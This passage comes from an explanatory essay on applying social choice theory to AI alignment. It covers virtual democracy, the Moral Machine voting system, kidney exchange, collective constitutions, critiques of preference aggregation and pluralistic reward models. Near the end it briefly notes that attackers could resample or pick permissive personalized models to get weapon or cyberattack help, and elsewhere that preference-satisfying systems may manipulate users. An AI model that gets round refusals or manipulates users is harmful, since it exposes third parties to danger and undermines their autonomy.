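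The answers also depended on how the researchers asked for preferences. One staff member's scoring rule favored poor areas, but the model fitted to her choices between pairs of organizations put more weight on travel time. She decided that the fitted model better reflected what mattered in practice. Another participant trusted only his explicit rule, although it predicted 76 percent of his choices on new pairs, compared with 90 percent for the fitted model. A voting rule can't determine whether the explicit rule or the fitted model represents a person's real preferences.

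### When the voters are predictions

Asking 23 people to rank hundreds of organizations for every donation would be impractical, so the system used a model of each person to predict their ranking and counted the predictions as votes. This approach is called virtual democracy. Because the predictions will sometimes be wrong, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on real ones.

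The Mallows model describes errors in predicting a person's ranking. Each additional pair that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. Predictions are nearly always right when φ is close to 0 and random when φ is 1. Adjacent alternatives in the person's ranking are the most likely to be swapped. With three alternatives and φ = 1/4, the prediction puts an adjacent pair in the right order 80 percent of the time, and the first and last alternatives in the right order 91 percent of the time.

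These errors can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 55 percent of a large population rank the painkiller replies D, H, R and the other 45 percent rank them H, R, D.

| | Real rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer D to H | **55%** | 48% |
| Prefer D to R | 55% | 59% |
| Prefer H to R | 100% | 80% |
| Borda points per 100 people for D, H, R | 110, **145**, 45 | 107, **132**, 61 |

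D's supporters rank D just above H, so the models often swap the two. The others rank H first and D last, so the models rarely swap them. D therefore loses more votes to these errors than it gains from them, and H becomes the Condorcet winner. The Borda order stays H, D, R.

Kahng and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If one alternative's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. But for every rule that follows the majority ranking whenever there is one, including Copeland and Ranked Pairs, there are large populations in which the rule almost certainly gets a pair wrong, even when all the real majorities are substantial. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives, the Borda count's error rate fell quickly as the gap between two alternatives' scores widened.

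This is a good argument for Borda in virtual democracy, but "robust" here means only that Borda gives the answer it would have given with perfect predictions. Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should win will object to H with either set of rankings. The theorem also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the eight factors leave out something many people care about, such as whether a pantry has a working refrigerator, the models may all err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help.

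The models' accuracy is also uncertain. Kahng and colleagues report that the models predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly. When Lee and colleagues tested 14 participants' fitted models on 50 new pairs, accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 percent and averaged 83 percent.

### Self-driving cars

The largest experiment with virtual democracy used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad, one of the website's creators, said its original purpose was only to describe people's preferences, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the data to build a system that makes these decisions (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They intended the system for cases where a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does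 not settle it.

The dataset contains about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. Each outcome has 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them belong to each of 20 types, such as "female doctor" or "dog". The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features to each person's choices. A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged people's weights into one model in advance. The system picks the outcome with the highest score under that model.

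Noothigattu and colleagues then prove that the choice among many voting rules no longer matters. The averaged model gives each outcome one score, and each simulated voter ranks the outcomes by those scores plus random noise. The outcome with the highest score wins, or ties for first, under every rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never penalizes an outcome for rising in the rankings. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions.

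They call this a satisfying solution to the problem of choosing a rule, but I think the averaging hides the problem. Suppose each of the original 100 painkiller annotators gives their first, second and third choices utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Plurality picks D and Borda picks H. The average utilities are 4.5 for D, 6 for H and 4.5 for R. If we replace the annotators with noisy copies of that average, most of them rank H first and both rules pick it. Averaging has replaced two opposing camps with a population that broadly agrees. Plurality and Borda now agree because the researchers had already chosen another rule, which is to add up utilities on whatever scale the fitted models use.

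Averaging does make the system consistent, because each outcome keeps the same score whatever the alternatives are. Removing a losing outcome therefore never changes the winner, although it can under ordinary Borda.

To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the system's choices with those of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. This test doesn't check the individual models themselves, which may be poor. Each person made about 14 comparisons on average, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features and 20 voters, the right winner was found 84 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92 percent of the time with 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, the figure fell to 75 percent. Noothigattu and colleagues note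 that later work improved the models by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution.

The voters were visitors to the website, and their votes counted equally, regardless of expertise or who would be at risk. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that users may have been poorly informed or answered hastily, though they expect much of this noise to cancel out. They also question whether gender and profession should influence who lives and who dies. The website's designers decided which features could count before anyone voted, because the models could use only the features they were given.

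### Kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but several sets can tie. In 2018, Rachel Freedman and co-authors used public opinion to break these ties. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared eight simplified types of patients. Freedman's team gave each type a weight, so that the chance of a random person preferring one type to another is the first type's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Among the tied sets, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total weight.

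Freedman and co-authors did not choose this rule on social choice grounds, and Noothigattu and colleagues say that no voting takes place. They see the use of the weights as the main limitation. If 90 percent of people would treat a young patient before an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times higher, but saving the young patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable.

The difference can change who gets a kidney. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1. One set of swaps helps a patient of the first type and one of the third, for a total of 10. Another helps two patients of the second type, for a total of 8, so the algorithm picks the first set. But these weights come from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which utility corresponds to the logarithm of the weight. If we add the natural logarithms instead, the first set gets 2.2 and the second gets 2.8, so the second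 set wins even though the survey answers are the same.

The weights' limited role reduces the harm they can do, since they never lower the number of patients who get a kidney. But even careful answers to such questions may be unstable. Conitzer and colleagues cite later research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers would have moral implications.

### Language models

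A short list of features can describe a donation recipient or a car accident but not a chatbot's reply, so developers have also asked the public about principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution for an AI model is already the product of aggregation, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and co-authors from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution for an AI model. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person, so most participants saw only a small fraction of the statements. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and turned the most widely supported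 into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups based on their votes, then measures support for a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second agree with a statement, it has 76 percent support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement that 60 percent of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher. Nash welfare gives the same order if we treat each group's level of agreement as its utility.

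This rule gives a small group as much influence as a large one, but unlike a vote by groups, it accounts for how divided each group is. In the example with nine people, A would score zero because nobody in the third group supports it, and B would win. The rule is meant to find statements with support across opposing groups. That is a social choice aim, but the researchers took the formula from the platform instead of deriving it from axioms.

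The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the other model and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. So public input can change a model's behavior without making it less capable. But none of these tests measured whether the people who voted would prefer its answers. The participants were all American, and the developers still decided which statements to merge and how to word the principles.

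For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible replies to prompts on which people's values differ. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes and adopted some of them. The participants acted as advisers, since OpenAI's staff chose which changes to adopt without a formal voting rule. How much the revisions affect users depends on how closely the models follow the document.

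Conitzer and colleagues propose applying virtual democracy to language models more directly. In one version, several people rank the replies to each prompt, and the developer combines their rankings with an explicitly chosen rule before training the reward model. In another, a model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate any reply. The developer uses it to simulate a representative sample of the affected population and combines the predicted ratings. This can be done even if the original annotators were not representative.

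The most ambitious version holds a simulated vote every time a user sends a prompt. With ten candidate replies and 100 simulated voters, it has to predict 1,000 ratings to choose one reply. The developer could change the voting rule or the groups' weights without retraining the chatbot, and could show users how each group voted, as the food donation system does for its dispatchers. But the predictions would have to be accurate for people nobody had asked. The groupwise algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues avoids such predictions by learning directly from users' comparisons and group memberships.

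## Should an AI system have one aggregated objective at all?

Simulating a vote on every prompt still gives everybody the same reply. People who disagree about the painkiller question might prefer a chatbot that doesn't settle the disagreement for them.

Defenders of aggregation point out that a chatbot has to respond, since even silence amounts to a refusal. Any policy therefore favors some annotators over others, and the developer has followed some rule in choosing it, written or not. For this reason, Conitzer and colleagues call ordinary RLHF on diverse feedback an opaque or flawed form of aggregation. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues add that a single reward fixes the tradeoffs between competing values while hiding how the developer made them. People can examine and criticize a rule once it is stated.

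This is a good argument for stating the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be a sum of preferences. Almost any policy maximizes some objective. Suppose the reference model produces the direct answer D, the hedged answer H and the refusal R equally often, and the weight λ on staying close to it is 1. Suppose also that the trained chatbot returns D 45 percent of the time, R 35 percent and H 20 percent, as it would if it picked a random annotator's favorite. The formula for the trained policy then implies that this chatbot maximizes a reward that puts D 0.81 and R 0.56 above H, even though H is both the Borda and the Condorcet winner. The dispute is over where the objective should come from and whether everybody should get the same one.

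### Choices that come before the vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes two proposals meant to spare designers from choosing an ethical view. In "bottom-up" ethics, an AI system learns its values from the people around it, as a child does. In "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, the system does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Baum argues that designers must make three ethical decisions before either process can start: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

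Standing, meaning whose preferences are counted, can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose the developer decides that parents of young children are underrepresented and adds 40 of them to the 100 annotators, and all 40 rank the replies R, H, D. The rules that gave different winners for the original 100 rankings now all give R. It has 75 of 140 first places, so it wins under plurality and instant runoff and is the Condorcet winner. It also wins the Borda count, by 170 points to 160 for H.

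A vote can't settle who should vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in it. Baum gives the example of American women, who gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. If AI systems had standing, whoever made the most copies of them could outvote everybody else.

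Measuring people's preferences is also difficult. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from minus 6 percent, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no value. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates. Even one person can give conflicting evidence. If an environmentalist speeds but says people should drive in ways that save energy, a car that learns from her driving may behave differently from one that learns from her answers.

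Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory should also help decide who gives feedback and in what form. They share some of Baum's doubts about measurement. Developers who "correct" people's answers for psychological biases may recover what people really value or may remove inconvenient feedback.

Baum is right that no voting procedure has a neutral starting point. But, as Baum concedes, a developer who picks an ethical theory instead faces similar questions, such as whether to count future generations. Baum also accepts that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views, which seems enough reason to keep it as an option. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that anyone who wants to change what a system based on social choice does can try to change society's values, or even who belongs to the society.

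### Fair principles instead of summed preferences

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Adding up preferences ignores how benefits are distributed, and the preferences are often inconsistent or misinformed. Building in the one true moral theory would not work either, because even someone who had found it could not convince everybody else and would have to impose it on them.

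Gabriel describes three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Anna Jobin and co-authors analyzed 84 AI ethics documents in 2019 and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. But the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

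The main weakness of relying on principles is that people who agree on them can still disagree when they apply them. All 100 annotators could accept both "prevent harm" and "respect people's autonomy" and still rank the three replies as they do now. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that principles conflict or favor neither response in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators currently settle such cases with too much freedom and too little scrutiny.

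Gabriel's second method is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might give priority to the worst-off. But Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend adding up utilities with equal weights. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should want the highest average utility. The two approaches can favor different replies, as the sum and leximin did earlier. The veil keeps people from favoring themselves, but it doesn't determine how much risk they should accept.

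The third method is democratic: people discuss and vote on principles, instead of the system adding up their preferences each time it acts. Gabriel values this because a vote can make principles legitimate as well as justified. Voting is still a form of social choice, and Gabriel acknowledges that questions about who votes and how may return. The advantage is that people can debate a few general principles in public, which they can't do with millions of separate comparisons.

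### What preferences fail to record

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the preference data itself as well as to combining it into one objective. When annotators choose between responses, they usually judge how well each one meets a criterion such as helpfulness. These judgments differ from what would benefit them personally and from what they think is best overall. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, though some of them might also think it shouldn't. If most annotators miss an antisemitic trope, counting everyone's judgment of harm equally will produce a harmful model under any voting rule.

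People may also be unable to compare two options, and their preferences change over time. A system that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences over a long period may end up manipulating them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A general assistant, for instance, should respect its user's values, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others directly. Such a standard can recommend an option that people were not given to compare. People who see the chatbot's role as similar to a pharmacist's might expect it to ask about an overdose first, which was not among the annotators' three replies.

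They also argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building an AI to maximize all of humanity's preferences has an incentive to do so, and that trying would risk concentrating enormous power. This is a strong objection to a single system that runs the world, but a much weaker one to a vote on how a chatbot should answer medical questions.

Defenders of aggregation can accept much of this. Social choice theory isn't limited to preferences, since Conitzer and colleagues note that it also covers grades and judgments about propositions. Several remedies that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest are aggregation rules, such as a veto for copyright holders or more weight for the people most at risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat people's stated preferences as information about what matters, and list social choice among the fields their approach needs.

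One difficulty with bargaining is that the result depends on what each side gets if they don't agree. Suppose two groups negotiate over the painkiller question. One values D at 10, H at 6 and R at 0, and the other, more cautious group values D at 0, H at 6 and R at 10. Under John Nash's bargaining solution, they choose the lottery over replies that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement, which here means having no chatbot. If having no chatbot is worth 0 to both, they agree on H. If it is worth 7 to the cautious group, that group won't accept H alone, and the solution changes to R 62.5 percent of the time and H otherwise, even though both groups value the replies as before.

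Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require a fair starting position or reasons that nobody can reasonably reject. Where real negotiation fails or takes too many resources, they suggest using the agreement people would have reached. But somebody has to predict that agreement, which raises Baum's measurement problem again.

### Three alternatives to a single answer

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people with different values without merging those values into one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions. An Overton pluralistic model presents all reasonable views on a subject, a steerable one adopts a particular perspective, and a distributional one gives different answers about as often as the population would. On the painkiller question, the main methods would produce these results, leaving aside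 the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the last three rows:

| Method | Output for the 100 annotators |
|---|---|
| One reward model | H most often |
| Sampling from reward models that match the real rankings | D 45%, R 35%, H 20% |
| Several answers side by side | D, H and R together |
| A model fitted to each user | D for 45 people, R for 35, H for 20 |

**A small set of reward models.** In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration: for every pair of responses x and y, the total weight of the models that prefer x to y should equal the share of annotators who do. For the 100 annotators, models that prefer H to D should hold 55 percent of the weight, those that prefer R to D 55 percent, and those that prefer H to R 65 percent. The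 method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer or sorting people into groups.

One reward model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but far fewer are enough. If we could draw k annotators at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators would typically be within about ten percentage points. The developer can't observe anyone's full reward function, however, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from the shares alone is NP-hard even for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximate set in steps:

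1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, keeping the split that majority labels discard.
2. Calculate how far the current set's predictions are from those shares.
3. Train another reward model on these errors, add it, and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on separate data stops falling, or until the set reaches a chosen size.

Researchers trained sets of eight reward models on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with scores from models. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice could. Improvement tapered off at around six models. The models in each set also ranked new responses differently from one another.

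The comparison uses a weak baseline. For the 100 annotators, always predicting the majority's choice gives an average squared error of 0.176. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages, each off by only five points here, which gives an error of 0.0025. So one reward model can describe disagreement well. The problem arises when the developer trains a policy on it and the policy moves toward H. Separate reward models can lead to separate policies, but the experiments only approximated those policies by selecting each reward model's highest-scoring responses from a pool, and they did not test whether users were better served.

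Perfect calibration also doesn't guarantee that everybody's favorite reply appears. Suppose reward models with 10 percent of the weight rank the replies D, H, R, those with 35 percent rank them D, R, H, and those with 55 percent rank them H, R, D. These weights match the annotators' pairwise shares exactly. But sampling from this set returns D 45 percent of the time and H 55 percent. It never returns R, although 35 annotators put R first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise data.

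A calibrated set may include a reward model with extreme views. A developer can provably remove the models that disagree with the population much more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak where opinion is divided. In one of the datasets, the average majority is 63 percent, so any reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least about 37 percent of the time, and none can disagree more than about 2.7 times as often as the best one. With a cutoff of 2.7 times, the guarantee allows a calibration error of about 0.35, which is more than the 0.25 maximum from predicting an even split on every pair.

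A developer can query every policy in such a set and either show all the answers or have a model merge them. *Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 system, combines a base model with models of particular communities and uses another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer.

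Adding perspectives doesn't always improve an answer, because a model can include views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two measures: coverage, the share of the views people support that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people support. If people support D, H and R, an answer with all three and one invented view has a coverage of 100 percent and a validity of 75 percent. An answer with only H has a coverage of 33 percent and a validity of 100 percent. Both measures depend on who drew up the list of supported views, so standing matters here too.

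Showing answers side by side fails the 35 annotators who want the chatbot to refuse the painkiller question, because the user would still see the dose next to the refusal. This method can represent different opinions about a subject, but not the opinion that the chatbot should withhold information. It is also little use to an AI agent that has to either delete a file or keep it.

If the developer can show only some of the answers, it needs a voting rule again. If it can show two, choosing D and R gives 80 annotators their favorite, more than any other pair does, but leaves out H, which beats both head-to-head.

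One alternative to a single aggregated objective is to fit a model to each user, but few users provide enough data to train a separate one. According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, developers can instead treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the proportions from a handful of comparisons. A small add-on then adapts the shared model to that person. Telling a model to adopt a perspective is easier, but the 2025 paper on calibrated rewards cites evidence that this often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

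If people care only about the replies they receive, and the estimates are right, personalization gives each of the 100 annotators their first choice. This is a large advantage over every voting rule, because no other method can then achieve higher welfare, whatever the annotators' utilities are, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's.

But annotators who rank R first may be thinking of other people's safety, and giving them a chatbot that refuses their own questions doesn't change how chatbots answer everyone else. New users also need a default until the developer learns something about them, and choosing that default is an ordinary aggregation problem. Personalization can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues kept their sets of reward models small.

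### Where one rule has to bind everyone

Conitzer and colleagues compare choosing between one AI system and several to the choice facing a group that can't agree on a restaurant. It may be better to split up than to force a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. But a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and several systems with different goals may come into conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest considering how much a system affects people other than its user. If it barely affects them, little is lost when each person has their own system.

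Requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack fail this test. If 99 personalized models refuse and one complies, an attacker can use the one that complies. Sampling has the same weakness, since an attacker can keep asking until the chatbot draws a permissive policy. A rule against dangerous help works only if it applies to every version of the system, including those whose users voted against it.

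A developer can therefore let people choose for themselves within limits that apply to everyone, but still has to set those limits. Setting them may be easier than aggregating preferences over all responses. If people disagree only about where on a scale from harmless to dangerous a model should start refusing, their preferences are probably single-peaked. In that case, choosing the median of their preferred thresholds avoids majority cycles, and no one can gain by misreporting their preference.

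However, the median doesn't account for who bears the risk. If 51 percent of people accept a danger that falls mainly on the other 49 percent, the median permits it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving priority to those most affected, or even deciding by the strongest objection. The developer would have to determine who is affected, and therefore who has standing, before any vote.
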